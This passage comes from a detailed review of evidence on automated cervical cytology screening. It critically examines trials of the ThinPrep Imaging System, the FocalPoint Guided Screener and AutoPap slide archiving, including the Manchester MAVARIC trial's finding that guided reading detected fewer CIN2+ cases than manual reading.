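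The laboratories enrolled 10,742 specimens. The researchers excluded 383 because of errors in running the study, 732 that the machine could not image and 77 judged unsatisfactory on at least one reading, which left 9,550. To decide the correct diagnosis, a panel of three pathologists then reviewed every slide on which the two readings differed, every slide judged abnormal on both, and a random 5% of those judged negative on both.

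| Panel's diagnosis | Slides | Sensitivity, manual | Sensitivity, guided | Specificity, manual | Specificity, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical cells or worse | 692 | 75.6% | 82.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| LSIL or worse | 375 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| HSIL or worse | 139 | 74.1% | 79.9% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The gain for atypical cells was statistically significant, but it came from two of the four laboratories. The difference for HSIL was eight slides, 111 against 103, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 percentage points worse to 12.6 percentage points better. There was essentially no difference for LSIL or worse.

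These sensitivities understate how well both methods protected women, because they count a slide as missed if the reader graded it too low. A woman whose slide was graded HSIL by the panel but LSIL by the cytotechnologist would still have had some follow-up. Calling an HSIL slide negative is the more serious mistake. Of the 138 HSIL slides, cytotechnologists called six negative when reading manually and two when guided by the machine. This difference favours the machine, but the numbers are again small.

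The random sample of agreed negatives improved on the AutoPap study, in which referees did not review slides that both procedures called negative. Among the 428 sampled slides, the panel found three with atypical cells and none with LSIL or HSIL. The researchers used this result to estimate how many of all 8,550 agreed negatives were abnormal. But finding no HSIL in 428 slides is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, or roughly 60 HSIL slides among the 8,550. In that case, the sensitivity of guided reading for HSIL would be about 56%, not 80%. The relative sensitivity of the two methods would not change, because both would have missed the same extra slides.

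Another limitation is that manual reading always came first. Anything that changed over the following weeks, such as a cytotechnologist's experience with the study or a faint memory of an unusual slide, could affect only the guided reading. Reading half the slides in the opposite order could have separated these effects from the effect of the machine. The panel also judged slides, not tissue, so the trial did not measure how many women with CIN2+ each method found.

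Guided reading was worse at recognising unsatisfactory slides. The panel's referee judged 58 slides unsatisfactory. Manual reading had identified 17 of them and guided reading only eight. Seeing 22 fields chosen for their interesting cells gives a cytotechnologist a poor idea of how many cells the rest of the slide holds. In response, Cytyc recommended that readers count cells, either in the 22 fields or in ten fields across the slide's diameter.

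Cytyc then changed the hardware and software and ran a smaller trial on 537 slides, to which it had added known abnormal ones. Sensitivity for HSIL or worse was 63.4% with manual reading and 74.4% with guided reading, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

### The FocalPoint Guided Screener

The FDA approved the FocalPoint Guided Screener for SurePath slides in late 2008, as CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves New Imaging System to Enhance Cervical Cancer Detection* (2008) reported. FocalPoint scans and scores the slide as before, and its software now stores up to ten fields most likely to contain abnormal cells. A motorised microscope then shows the cytotechnologist these fields. Anything abnormal in them leads to a full reading of the slide, as with ThinPrep. Unlike ThinPrep, the system still ranks slides and includes a second reading of the highest-ranked ones.

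Because FocalPoint produces both a score and a set of fields, a laboratory can in principle archive the lowest-scoring slides as NFR and use guided reading for the rest. Kitchener and colleagues describe the system this way, with the Guided Screener used for slides that the machine has marked for review. But BD's 2022 manual applies the 25% NFR allowance only to the scanner used on its own. In the manual's Guided Screener workflow, every slide that the machine processes successfully goes to a person. A laboratory that wants to combine the two needs to check what its regulator has approved.

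Wilbur and colleagues published the Guided Screener trial in 2009. Laboratories screened 12,313 slides both manually and with the machine, and experts determined the correct diagnosis from the slides. With the machine, sensitivity for HSIL or worse rose from 65.7% to 85.3%, while specificity fell by 2.6 percentage points. For LSIL or worse, sensitivity rose from 76.4% to 86.1% and specificity fell by 1.9 points. The two methods did not differ significantly for atypical cells or worse.

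Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 slides, 100 of which are HSIL or worse. With the trial's figures, guided reading would find about 20 more of those 100, but it would also grade about 257 more of the other slides too high, or roughly 13 for each extra HSIL slide found. Some of the women with overgraded slides would have LSIL and need follow-up anyway, but others would have unnecessary colposcopies. The ThinPrep trial showed no such loss of specificity.

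Despite the gain of almost 20 points in sensitivity, negative predictive value moved only from 99.4% to 99.7%.

The whole gain can't be credited to the ten fields, because the guided procedure also used the machine to choose slides for a second reading, while the manual procedure used ordinary manual quality control. As with AutoPap, choosing slides for a second reading more effectively can raise the total found without improving the first reading. The published comparison does not separate the two effects. The Guided Screener also had more room to improve on manual reading, which found 65.7% of HSIL slides in this trial, compared with 74.1% in the ThinPrep trial.

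### Better slides or better reading

Independent evidence for the ThinPrep system came from an Australian study of 55,164 women, paid for by the National Health and Medical Research Council, according to Imaging Technology News. Davey and colleagues published it in 2007. They used split samples, putting cells from one scrape of the cervix onto two slides, a conventional smear and a ThinPrep slide. Cytologists read the conventional smear manually and the ThinPrep slide with the Imaging System. When the results disagreed, the researchers looked for a tissue diagnosis.

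Kitchener and colleagues report that the combination of ThinPrep and the machine found 1.29 more confirmed high-grade cases per 1,000 women, or about 71 women in the whole study. It also classified 8.6 more slides per 1,000 as low grade and produced fewer unsatisfactory slides (1.8% against 3.1%). These data are better than those from either approval trial because tissue samples confirmed the additional high-grade cases.

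But the study changed both the slide and the way of reading it. A cytologist reading the ThinPrep slide without the machine might also have found more disease. Davey and colleagues could therefore show that the combination beat the conventional smear, but not that the machine contributed to the improvement. Halford and colleagues had the same problem with a larger set of 87,284 split samples, and their gain was much smaller. Among 1,083 women with biopsy-confirmed high-grade lesions, machine-assisted reading of ThinPrep slides was correct in 61% and conventional screening in 59.4%.

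Roberts and colleagues solved the problem by adding a third reading. For 11,416 split samples, they had the ThinPrep slides read both manually and with the machine.

| Slide and reading | False negatives |
|---|---|
| Conventional smear, manual | 28 |
| ThinPrep, guided | 14 |
| ThinPrep, manual | 9 |

The third row suggests that the ThinPrep slides, rather than the machine, account for the halving of false negatives between the first two rows, and that the machine slightly reduced the improvement. Sensitivity for high-grade disease was 86.8% when people read the ThinPrep slides manually and 81.1% when they used the machine. That difference is five false negatives and could easily be chance, so it does not prove that guided reading is worse, but it shows that the Australian result should not count as evidence for the machine.

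Other laboratories compared ThinPrep slides they had read manually with those they read after buying the machine. The share of slides they called HSIL rose by 20% in Dziura and colleagues' series, 38% in Lozano's, 42% in Miller and colleagues' and 54% in Papillo and colleagues'. Lozano also checked biopsies, which confirmed CIN2+ for 83% of HSIL reports with the machine and 84% without it. This suggests that most of the additional reports were correct.

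These increases are hard to reconcile with the approval trial, in which the same people read the same slides both ways and reported HSIL or worse 158 times with manual reading and 145 times with guided reading. Other changes in the laboratories at the same time most likely explain the difference. Different women came for screening, staff had fresh training, and any laboratory that had been using another stain had to switch to Cytyc's. Both readings in the approval trial used Cytyc's stain, so any effect it has would appear only in the before-and-after comparisons.

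Scotland avoided the slide problem because all its slides were already ThinPrep. In 2008 the Scottish Government's health department began a study to compare 40,000 slides read manually with 40,000 read with the Imaging System. Two laboratories imaged and reviewed slides, and four others reviewed them remotely. Kitchener and colleagues report that guided reading performed as well as manual reading in the first two phases. This is useful evidence from routine laboratories, but the two methods were applied to different women's slides. Even with the full 80,000, if about 1% were high grade, each method would have about 400 high-grade slides to find. Chance could then produce a difference of around 14% between the methods, so the study could not reliably detect a loss of 5%.

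There is less independent evidence on the Guided Screener. *Cervicovaginal cytology in patients undergoing pelvic radiotherapy using the Focalpoint system* (Stein, Fregnani and colleagues, 2015) describes a study at a Brazilian cancer hospital in which cytotechnologists reread SurePath slides with the screener a year after reading them manually. Among 8,967 slides from women without earlier radiotherapy, the manual readings flagged 131 with CIN2+ on biopsy and the guided readings flagged 126. The comparison somewhat favored manual reading, because only the first readers had the patient's clinical details and doctors would have decided whom to biopsy largely from the first reading. The hospital's patients were also not an ordinary screening population, and the agreement between the two readings was far from perfect.

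### How many slides a day

Guided reading is attractive mainly because it is fast. In the ThinPrep trial, laboratories averaged 68 to 80 slides per eight-hour day with manual reading and 109 to 204 with the machine. The fastest cytotechnologist reached a rate of 320 on one day, or one slide every 90 seconds, including full readings of any abnormal slides. These rates are extrapolated to eight hours. At the fastest laboratory, cytotechnologists averaged only 4.5 hours of guided reading a day, and nobody knows whether they could have kept up the same speed and accuracy for eight.

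The American limit of 100 slides in eight hours applies to manual reading. For machines that show only part of a slide, the federal government let the manufacturer set the limit, which it was supposed to base on a study of reading speed. Cytyc and the FDA agreed on 200 slides a day. A slide read in full counted as one of the 200, as long as the cytotechnologist read no more than 100 that way.

This was generous, because an abnormal slide takes longer with the machine than without it. The cytotechnologist looks at the 22 fields and then has to read the entire slide as well. Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information*, the later instructions for the same system from the company that now sells it, introduced a weighted count. A slide counts as 0.5 if the cytotechnologist looks only at the selected fields, 1 for a full manual reading alone and 1.5 for both, and the total may not exceed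 100. If a fraction *f* of the slides need a full reading after the selected fields, the most slides a person may read in a day is

N = 100 / (0.5 + *f*).

| Share needing a full reading | Maximum slides a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 200 |
| 10% | 166 |
| 20% | 142 |
| 30% | 125 |

A cytotechnologist who read 200 slides under the old limit, 40 of them in full, would be 40% over the new one. The fastest laboratory in the approval trial averaged 204 slides a day, which would exceed the new limit even if no slide had needed a full reading. Hologic also warns supervisors not to treat the maximum as a target.

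The weights are higher for the Integrated Imager. A slide on which the cytotechnologist views only the selected fields counts as 0.85 if the cytotechnologist waits while the machine scans it, and 0.65 if the laboratory scans the slides beforehand. Hologic derived these weights from a study in which three cytotechnologists read sets of slides that were each about 10% abnormal. One went on to read the whole slide in about 15% of cases, and another in about a third. The work saved by guided reading therefore depends greatly on how readily the cytotechnologist suspects an abnormality.

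Speed also affects the comparison with manual reading. Stein and colleagues cite Renshaw and Elsheikh, who tried to reconcile the results of three large trials and concluded that manual readers match the machines only at very low workloads, 41 slides a day or fewer. The manual readers in the ThinPrep trial worked much faster than that. Guided reading can look good in a trial because the manual readers were hurried, and the advantage may disappear in a laboratory that gives its staff more time.

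### What the person at the microscope can catch

Guided reading appears safer than NFR because a person looks at every slide and can correct one kind of mistake, which nobody can do for a slide marked NFR. If the selected fields contain abnormal cells, the cytotechnologist can recognise them, read the whole slide and send it to a pathologist, even if the software rated those cells as unimportant.

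If the software selects 22 normal fields from a slide with a small patch of abnormal cells elsewhere, even a careful, experienced cytotechnologist will see nothing wrong and report the slide as negative. The software has in effect cleared the slide, although the record shows that a person read it.

Let *v* be the share of abnormal slides on which the selected fields show something abnormal, and *t* the share of those on which the cytotechnologist notices it. Guided reading then finds *v* × *t* of all abnormal slides. With NFR, first readers find (1 − *m*) × *s*, where *m* is the share of abnormal slides the machine misses and *s* is the share a person finds by reading in full. The formulas have the same form, with 1 − *v* corresponding to *m*, and the reader's skill cannot reduce 1 − *v*. Hologic's 2.0% for HSIL slides and 35.7% for glandular ones are rough upper limits on 1 − *v* for the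 slides in that study, since some of those failures will have been the reader's.

Guided reading also leaves more of the material unseen than archiving does. If 15% of ThinPrep slides get a full reading and the cytotechnologist sees 22 of 120 fields on the other 85%, nobody looks at about 69% of the total area. A laboratory that archives a quarter of its slides with FocalPoint and reads the rest in full leaves 25% unseen. "A person looks at every slide" is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds. This doesn't make guided reading more dangerous, because the 22 fields are the most suspicious ones on each slide and a random patch of a normal slide contains little of diagnostic value.

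The two designs also differ in how easily a laboratory can discover the machine's mistakes. NFR slides form a separate, labelled group, so a laboratory can have people read a few thousand of them in full to find out what the machine missed. With guided reading, the slides on which the machine selected the wrong fields are mixed in with all the other negatives, including those on which the cytotechnologist overlooked abnormal cells in the selected fields. To tell the two kinds of error apart, someone has to reread the whole slide, find the abnormal cells and check whether they were in one of the selected fields.

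In a laboratory that combined NFR with the Guided Screener, a quarter of the slides would go unseen, as would most of the area of the rest. The two risks probably overlap, because the same software scores the slides and selects the fields. If an abnormal slide scores low enough for NFR, the software has also found little on it worth showing, so viewing ten fields from it might not have helped. Having people review the ten fields from each of a large set of NFR slides, and then read those slides in full, would measure how many abnormal slides the brief review can catch.

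## Laboratory studies of the cleared slides in Italy and elsewhere

AutoPap's approval study did not establish how much disease the archived slides held. Laboratories in Italy, Switzerland and Australia investigated this by re-examining such slides or following the women, in studies published between 2001 and 2007. They found very little high-grade disease in the cleared slides, but most of the studies were too small, or checked the slides too lightly, to exclude a loss of several per cent.

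### A quick look at 24,503 cleared slides

Bulgaresi and colleagues published the largest review of NFR slides in 2006. Their Italian laboratory used AutoPap for primary screening and gave 24,503 NFR slides a rapid review as a quality check. According to Kitchener and colleagues, the reviewers called 98.6% of the slides negative and 0.4% inadequate. On another 0.4%, they saw atypical cells that were probably a harmless reaction. On 31 slides, about one in 790, they saw atypical cells that suggested a true lesion, or a more serious abnormality.

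The laboratory checked these 31 slides again before referring anyone for colposcopy. From the follow-up, Bulgaresi and colleagues estimated that an NFR result had a negative predictive value of 99.99%. With 24,503 slides, that means two or three women had disease, because one would round to 100.00% and four to 99.98%. At a minute a slide, the review that found them would have taken about 400 hours.

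But only 51.6% of the women asked to have repeat cytology did so, and 83.3% of those referred for colposcopy had it. If the laboratory asked for repeat smears from the 98 women with probably harmless changes and referred all 31 of the others for colposcopy, about 47 women never had the smear and five never had the colposcopy. Five is probably too many, because no whole number of women out of 31 gives 83.3%, so the laboratory most likely referred fewer than 31 after its second check.

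How much these 52 women matter depends on the measure. Calculating the share of disease missed requires an estimate of all the disease in the population. If the NFR slides were 20% of those processed, the laboratory screened about 122,500 women. At three high-grade slides per 1,000, the rate in another Italian series described below, readers would have found high-grade disease in about 370 women from the slides they read. The table starts from three known cases among the NFR slides.

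| Assumption about the 52 women | Cases among NFR slides | Negative predictive value | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None had disease | 3 | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| They had disease as often as the women who attended | up to 6 | 99.98% | up to 1.6% |
| 20% had disease | 13 | 99.95% | 3.4% |
| All had disease | 55 | 99.78% | 13% |

The second row assumes that all three known cases came from the repeat-smear group, where attendance was worst. The 20% in the third row is the top of the English range for women with low-grade slides, a pessimistic figure for changes that looked harmless. The last row is unrealistic, but even there the negative predictive value stays close to 99.8%. Non-attendance could therefore have quadrupled the missed share while barely changing the negative predictive value that Bulgaresi and colleagues reported.

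The other 24,000 or so women are a bigger source of uncertainty. Their slides passed a rapid review, so nobody invited them for further tests. A reviewer who spends a minute on a slide can easily overlook a small group of abnormal cells, especially when the machine has rated the slide as probably normal. If one in 1,000 of these women had CIN2+, that would add 24 cases and raise the missed share to about 7%. The laboratory could have measured how often its reviewers overlooked abnormal cells by mixing in slides known to be abnormal, as at least two Welsh laboratories did.

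### Waiting for the next smear

A 2007 study by Troni and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, started with 33,646 women who had a negative smear. According to Kitchener and colleagues, about 30% of the women had been randomly assigned to manual reading, and AutoPap had screened the rest. Among the 30,658 women who returned for their next smear, Troni and colleagues found no significant difference in CIN2+ between the two groups.

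This design can reveal disease that every reader missed the first time, because the woman has a new sample taken. A lesion that left 40 abnormal cells on the old slide may have grown and left thousands on the new one. The new sample may also pick up a lesion that the first spatula never touched, which rereading the old slide cannot find.

The count of second-round cases also includes lesions that began after the first smear and leaves out missed lesions that healed before the second. Both problems make it harder to detect a difference between the groups. The second-round figures also omit the 2,988 women who did not return. Any whose missed lesion became a cancer with symptoms might have gone straight to a hospital instead.

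The larger problem is that the study had little chance of detecting even a poor machine. If 2 in 1,000 women have CIN2+ at their next smear after a negative manual reading, the manual group of about 9,200 women would have 18 cases. The AutoPap group of about 21,500 would have 43 if the machine were just as safe. With so few cases, the study could reliably detect only a doubling of the rate.

Suppose the laboratory had cleared a fifth of the slides at random instead of using AutoPap. If 3 in 1,000 women had high-grade disease at the first smear, the laboratory would have archived about 13 cases in the AutoPap group that it might otherwise have caught. The rate at the next smear would have risen from 2 to at most 2.6 per 1,000, and the study would have had only about a one-in-six chance of finding that difference statistically significant.

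Much of this weakness comes from dilution, because people read about four-fifths of the slides in the AutoPap group. Comparing only the NFR women with the manual group would be far more informative. Under the same assumptions, the lottery would produce a rate of 5 per 1,000 among the NFR women, compared with 2 per 1,000 in the manual group. A study of this size would detect that difference about 80% of the time. Kitchener and colleagues report only the comparison between the whole groups.

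### Where the machine put the abnormal slides

Other researchers had people read the slides first, then checked where the machine had ranked the abnormal ones. Vassilakos, Carrel and colleagues did this in Geneva with 9,665 slides made by the method now called SurePath (*Use of automated primary screening on liquid-based, thin-layer preparations*, 2002). AutoPap processed 8,688 of them. Rank 1 is the most suspicious fifth of the slides marked for review. The slide counts in the second column follow from the group's companion paper on HPV testing.

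| Reader's diagnosis | Slides | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIL or worse | 47 | 85.2% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSIL | 188 | 47.4% | 20.8% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Atypical cells | 129 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 12.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

None of the 47 high-grade slides was in the NFR group, but the true share of high-grade slides that would be placed there could still be as high as about 3/47, or 6%. The pattern across the ranks is more reassuring than the zero alone, because the number of high-grade slides falls from 40 to 6 to 1 and reaches zero well before the NFR group. da Silva, da Silva and colleagues later found no high-grade slides in the lowest review rank either, among 10,165 slides at a Brazilian cancer hospital.

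The machine did less well with low-grade slides. It cleared 5.8% of those with LSIL and, judging by the companion paper's figures, about 23% of all slides, so it missed about a quarter as many LSIL slides as random clearing would have. If CIN2+ was as common at each grade in Geneva as in England, two or three of the 14 cleared slides with LSIL or atypical cells would be from women with CIN2+, the disease that screening is meant to find. The machine would then have missed almost 3% of all the CIN2+ in the set, even though it cleared no HSIL slides.

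*Evaluation of the FocalPoint GS system performance in an Italian population-based screening* (Passamonti, Bulletti and colleagues, 2007) had more high-grade slides. FocalPoint processed 34,004 of 37,306 conventional smears and cleared 7,399 of those (21.8%). Nine of the 418 abnormal slides were cleared, all with minor abnormalities. None of the 102 slides with HSIL or worse was cleared, but with so few slides, the true share of high-grade slides missed could still be as high as about 3%. Six of the 102 fell outside the high-score ranks, so high-grade slides came closer to the clearing threshold than in Geneva.

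Passamonti and colleagues also checked the NFR slides less thoroughly than the slides marked for review. Slides marked for review had a guided reading and then a rapid manual screening, while the NFR slides had only the rapid screening. Abnormalities that take longer to find were therefore more likely to be missed on the NFR slides. The rapid screening found abnormalities on 0.12% of the NFR slides, almost exactly the rate at which Bulgaresi and colleagues' reviewers saw probable lesions.

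The rate was much higher in an Australian study. Stevens, Milne and colleagues (2004), in *Effectiveness of AutoPap system location-guided screening in the evaluation of cervical cytology smears*, compared manual and machine-assisted reading of 6,000 conventional slides and sent disagreements to a panel. Kitchener and colleagues report that the machine cleared 986 slides, of which 975 were normal. That leaves 11 abnormal slides (1.1%), about nine times the rate in the Italian studies. The Australian set may have contained more abnormal slides, and a full manual reading will also find more of them than a rapid review.

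In that study, the AutoPap procedure missed 92 abnormal slides, about five of them high grade, and found 35 that manual reading had missed. At most 11 of the 92 were NFR slides, so clearing slides accounted for only a small share of the misses. A person had examined the other missed slides, at least 81, with the help of the machine's printed map of suspicious areas. Ronco, Vineis and colleagues (2003) had better results with the same kind of map in *Impact of the AutoPap (currently Focalpoint) primary screening system location guide use*. Their readers detected every slide with a squamous lesion and took 40% less time, but the test covered only 481 smears.

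*Performance of the AutoPap Primary Screening System in the detection of high-risk cases* (Alasio, 2001) reports on a series of 14,779 smears. The machine marked 2,912 slides "no further review" (NFR), or 22% of those it processed. Every case of HSIL or cancer confirmed on tissue came from the top two ranks, and no significant abnormalities were found in the NFR slides. However, the abstract describes manual screening only of the slides marked for review, so the NFR slides may not have been read, in which case the lack of findings is little evidence that they were normal.

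### Adding an HPV test

The Geneva group then used 8,676 of the same slides to look for a way to archive more (Vassilakos, Petignat and colleagues, 2002, *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*). They proposed archiving the NFR slides and those in the two lowest review ranks, as long as the woman tested negative for HPV.

The NFR slides and the two lowest ranks made up 54% of all slides and held 55 of the 352 abnormal ones (16%), too many to archive without an HPV test. Requiring a negative HPV test reduced the archive to 49% of all slides and left only 16 abnormal slides in it (4.5%), eight with atypical cells and eight with LSIL. The laboratory could therefore archive about twice as many slides as with NFR alone, while missing a similar share of the abnormal ones.

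The combination worked because the machine's score and the HPV test measure different things. In a sample of 909 unselected women, 9.8% of those with high-scoring slides and 9.3% of those with low-scoring slides had HPV. The HPV test therefore caught 39 abnormal slides that the machine had ranked low. The machine gave high scores to two slides with HSIL or worse from women who tested negative for HPV.

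The 49% is partly extrapolated. Apart from the sample of 909, the group tested only women with an abnormal slide or an earlier abnormal result, and assumed that HPV was equally common in everyone else.

### What the studies used as the truth

The table gives the missed share for each grade where the published figures allow it.

| Study | Share cleared | Lower-grade slides cleared | High-grade disease cleared | Reference standard |
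|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaresi and colleagues | Not reported | 31 probable lesions or worse in 24,503 NFR slides | Two or three women | Rapid review, then colposcopy or biopsy |
| Troni and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | No significant difference between groups | CIN2+ at the next smear |
| Vassilakos and colleagues, machine alone | About 23% | LSIL 5.8%, atypical cells 2.3% | 0 of 47 | Manual reading |
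| Vassilakos and colleagues, with HPV test | 49% | 16 of 307 (5.2%) | 0 of 45 | Manual reading |
| Passamonti and colleagues | 21.8% | 9 of 316 (2.8%) | 0 of 102 | Rapid manual screening |
| Stevens and colleagues | About 16% | 11 abnormal slides of unreported grade | Not reported separately | Agreement of two readings, or a panel |
| Alasio | 22% | None judged significant | None; total not reported | Manual reading, with tissue for severe cases |

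The machine cleared none of the 149 high-grade slides from Passamonti and colleagues (102) and Geneva (47), so the upper limit for the share it clears is about 2%. This is good evidence that the machine rarely clears a slide on which a person can see high-grade cells. It is weaker evidence about disease in the women, because most of these researchers relied on human readings and had few tissue results. Even Passamonti and colleagues had tissue results for only 67% of the abnormal slides.

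Using manual reading as the standard can also make the machine look less accurate than it is. In Geneva, 64% of the slides with atypical cells and 16% of those with LSIL came from women who tested negative for HPV. Readers had probably overcalled some of these slides, so some of the machine's "misses" may have been correct. A more dangerous error occurs when the reader and the machine both pass a slide with a few abnormal cells, and the data do not show it.

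Some researchers also added known abnormal slides to their sets. This provided enough high-grade cases to study in two studies supported by the manufacturer TriPath, each with 1,275 SurePath slides. In one of them, the machine marked every HSIL slide for review. But somebody had already recognised the added slides as abnormal, so such sets contain too few of the difficult slides that readers overlook.

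The studies are also less independent than they appear in the table. Both Geneva papers use the same slides, and Bulgaresi, Cariaggi and Ciatto all worked on both the rapid review and Troni's study. All three also worked on an earlier comparison, by Confortini and colleagues (2003), which found AutoPap and manual reading about equally sensitive on 14,145 smears. There, the same cytotechnologist read each slide a second time only three or four days after the first, and could have remembered an unusual one.

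### When the machine paid for itself

Confortini and colleagues also estimated that AutoPap could match the cost of manual screening only if a laboratory processed 60,000 slides a year and the machine cleared 30% of them.

Both conditions were hard to meet. The American label allowed at most 25%, and the Italian machines cleared less than that. In Passamonti and colleagues' series, the NFR slides were only 19.8% of all slides received, because the machine could not process some slides. Clearing 30% of 60,000 slides saves 18,000 readings. At 19.8%, a laboratory would need about 91,000 slides a year to save as many. This assumes the machine's cost is fixed and all the savings come from unread slides. A charge for each slide would raise the number, while faster reading of the remaining slides would lower it.

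Few Italian centres handled such volumes. In a later assessment, *Computer-assisted Pap test for cervical cancer screening*, Italian researchers suggested that several centres share one scanner and review the slides at their own microscopes. They judged that a single centre could not afford the machine for quality control alone, and that automation made more sense where cytologists were better paid. According to *Health Technology Assessment of Computer-Assisted Pap Test Screening in Italy*, the researchers got their prices from the manufacturers. By sharing a scanner, small laboratories would together have enough slides to make it economic, but they would have to send their slides away and wait for them to come back, as PAPNET's customers had.

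## MAVARIC: guided reading against full manual reading

In MAVARIC (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology), manual reading detected 660 women with CIN2+, and guided reading of the same slides would have detected 608. Kitchener and colleagues ran the trial in Manchester from 2006 to 2009, using both the ThinPrep Imaging System and the FocalPoint Guided Screener. They advised the English screening programme against adopting guided reading.

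Earlier trials had given little indication of this result. Most had changed how slides were prepared as well as how they were read, or lacked tissue diagnoses, and none had been large enough to show whether guided reading found as much confirmed CIN2+ as manual reading. A 2005 review for the Health Technology Assessment programme, which funds research for the National Health Service (NHS), had called for rigorous public research on these machines. The same programme funded MAVARIC, and neither manufacturer helped run the trial or analyse the results.

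### Two readings of the same slide

ThinPrep and SurePath slides need different machines, and a doctor's practice could not easily use both kinds of vial. The researchers therefore randomly assigned whole practices and clinics to one brand or the other, balancing the groups by area so that the women in each would have similar levels of deprivation. However, 22 of the 174 practices and clinics sent the wrong brand because of local contracts, and about 29% of the samples came from places outside the randomisation. The average deprivation scores were still similar. These departures weaken the comparison between the two brands, but not the main comparison, which applied both reading methods to the same slide.

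The researchers then randomly assigned each slide to manual reading only (24,566 slides) or to guided reading followed by manual reading (48,271). They had planned to include 100,000 women, according to the trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *A comparison of automated technology and manual cervical screening* (2005). Recruitment was slow, so they halved the planned manual-only group and kept the target for the group read both ways, which provided the main result.

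The trial included manual-only slides mainly to stop the manual readers from knowing which slides someone had already read with a machine. Guided readers left no ink marks and wrote their results on a separate sheet. A coordinator removed the sheet and put the slides back in the ordinary queue. The laboratory also used the ThinPrep machine's darker stain on every ThinPrep slide, so that the colour would not identify the trial slides. The manual readers do not seem to have read slides differently in the paired group. Among routine samples, they reported abnormalities on 5.48% of adequate slides in that group and 5.52% in the manual-only group.

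Both methods included the laboratory's usual checks. Every negative or inadequate slide got a rapid review, and senior staff checked anything abnormal. Slides that FocalPoint marked NFR skipped the guided reading and went straight to rapid review. The machines could not process 1,721 slides (3.6%). For these, the manual result counted for both methods, because a working laboratory would have read them manually.

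The worse of the two results decided whether the woman went for colposcopy, so a woman flagged by only one method still had the examination that could show whether that method was right. If the worse result was low grade, she normally had an HPV test first. In the analysis, a reading counted as positive if it would have led to colposcopy on its own. The main outcome was CIN2+ on tissue taken within a year. The pathologists examining the tissue knew the slide's grade but not which group it was in.

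### Fifty-two fewer cases

The table covers the 707 women in the paired group who had CIN2+ and an adequate result from both readings.

| | Guided positive | Guided negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual positive | 577 | 83 | 660 |
| Manual negative | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| Total | 608 | 99 | 707 |

The 16 women whom both methods missed had a colposcopy for some other reason, such as an earlier abnormal result. More than 44,000 other women were negative on both readings, and almost none of them had a colposcopy, so the number with undetected disease is unknown. The relative sensitivity doesn't depend on it:

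relative sensitivity = 608 / 660 = 0.92.

Guided reading therefore found 8% fewer cases than manual reading. The 95% confidence interval comes from dividing and multiplying this ratio by

exp(1.96 × √[(83 + 31) / (608 × 660)]) = 1.034,

which gives 0.89 to 0.95. The results chapter prints the same interval. The executive summary has 0.85 as the lower limit, evidently a misprint.

The researchers had decided that guided reading would be acceptable if its sensitivity was less than five percentage points below that of manual reading. The trial could not measure the true sensitivity of manual reading, so they took a figure of 79% from a review of studies of liquid-based cytology. Guided reading would then have a sensitivity of 0.92 × 79%, or 72.7%, which is 6.3 points lower.

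On the same assumption, the confidence interval for the loss runs from about 4 points to almost 9. For guided reading to pass, the whole interval had to be below 5. The trial therefore showed that guided reading was worse than manual reading and failed to show that the loss was tolerable. It did not prove that the loss was more than 5 points, since the interval includes smaller values.

The 79% is open to question, because the few low-risk studies of conventional smears that properly checked negative results had found a sensitivity of only 51%. If manual sensitivity in Manchester had been that low, the same ratio would mean a loss of 4 points. But the upper end of the interval would be about 5.5 points, so guided reading would still have failed, as it would for any manual sensitivity above 46%.

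The loss was smaller for more serious disease. Of the women with CIN3+, 340 were found by both methods, 39 by manual reading alone and 21 by guided reading alone. The relative sensitivity of guided reading was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.91 to 0.99). Subtracting these cases from the CIN2+ totals shows that manual reading found 281 women with CIN2 only and guided reading found 247, a loss of 12%. About two-thirds of the 52 cases were therefore CIN2, some of which would have gone away untreated. The other 18 were CIN3 or worse, so missing them matters more.

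Guided reading was slightly more specific than manual reading (97.3% against 96.8%, a ratio of 1.006), with 1,218 women without CIN2+ flagged, compared with 1,478. Manual reading led to 312 more women being sent for colposcopy, of whom 52, or one in six, had CIN2+. The programme already accepted similar odds when it referred women with low-grade slides and a positive HPV test, so by that standard the additional colposcopies were worthwhile.

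The two machines did about equally badly. The next table includes only routine samples from women aged 25 to 64.

| System | CIN2+, manual | CIN2+, guided | Relative sensitivity, CIN2+ | Relative sensitivity, CIN3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FocalPoint | 207 | 187 | 0.90 (0.85 to 0.96) | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| ThinPrep | 214 | 197 | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.03) |

ThinPrep looks better for CIN3+, but the difference between the systems could easily be due to chance. Each system had only about 130 women with CIN3+, and the trial was not designed to determine which was better.

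### Abnormal cells that people saw and passed

Of the 83 cases that only manual reading found, 54 had a low-grade manual result and 29 a high-grade one. Overall, the final result was low-grade for 5.5% of slides with manual reading and 4.2% with guided reading.

The HPV results suggest that many slides read as negative in the guided reading were abnormal, and that the manual readers were not calling too many normal slides abnormal. The laboratory obtained HPV results for 731 women whose guided reading was negative, usually because their manual reading was not negative. About 44% of these women had HPV, whereas Kitchener and colleagues would have expected roughly 15% among women with truly normal slides.

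Two cytopathologists and the trial's laboratory coordinator re-examined the selected fields, without knowing the original results, to separate the machines' errors from the cytoscreeners'. They could assess 61 of the 83 slides. Technical problems had made 16 of the other 22 unavailable, nearly all of them FocalPoint slides.

On 46 of the 61 slides, the fields contained abnormal cells that the cytoscreener had misjudged. The reviewers saw nothing abnormal in the fields from the other 15, so the machine had presumably failed to show the abnormal cells. Six of those 15 were NFR slides, for which no cytoscreener was asked to view any fields, so the machine selected the wrong fields on only nine of the slides that went to guided reading.

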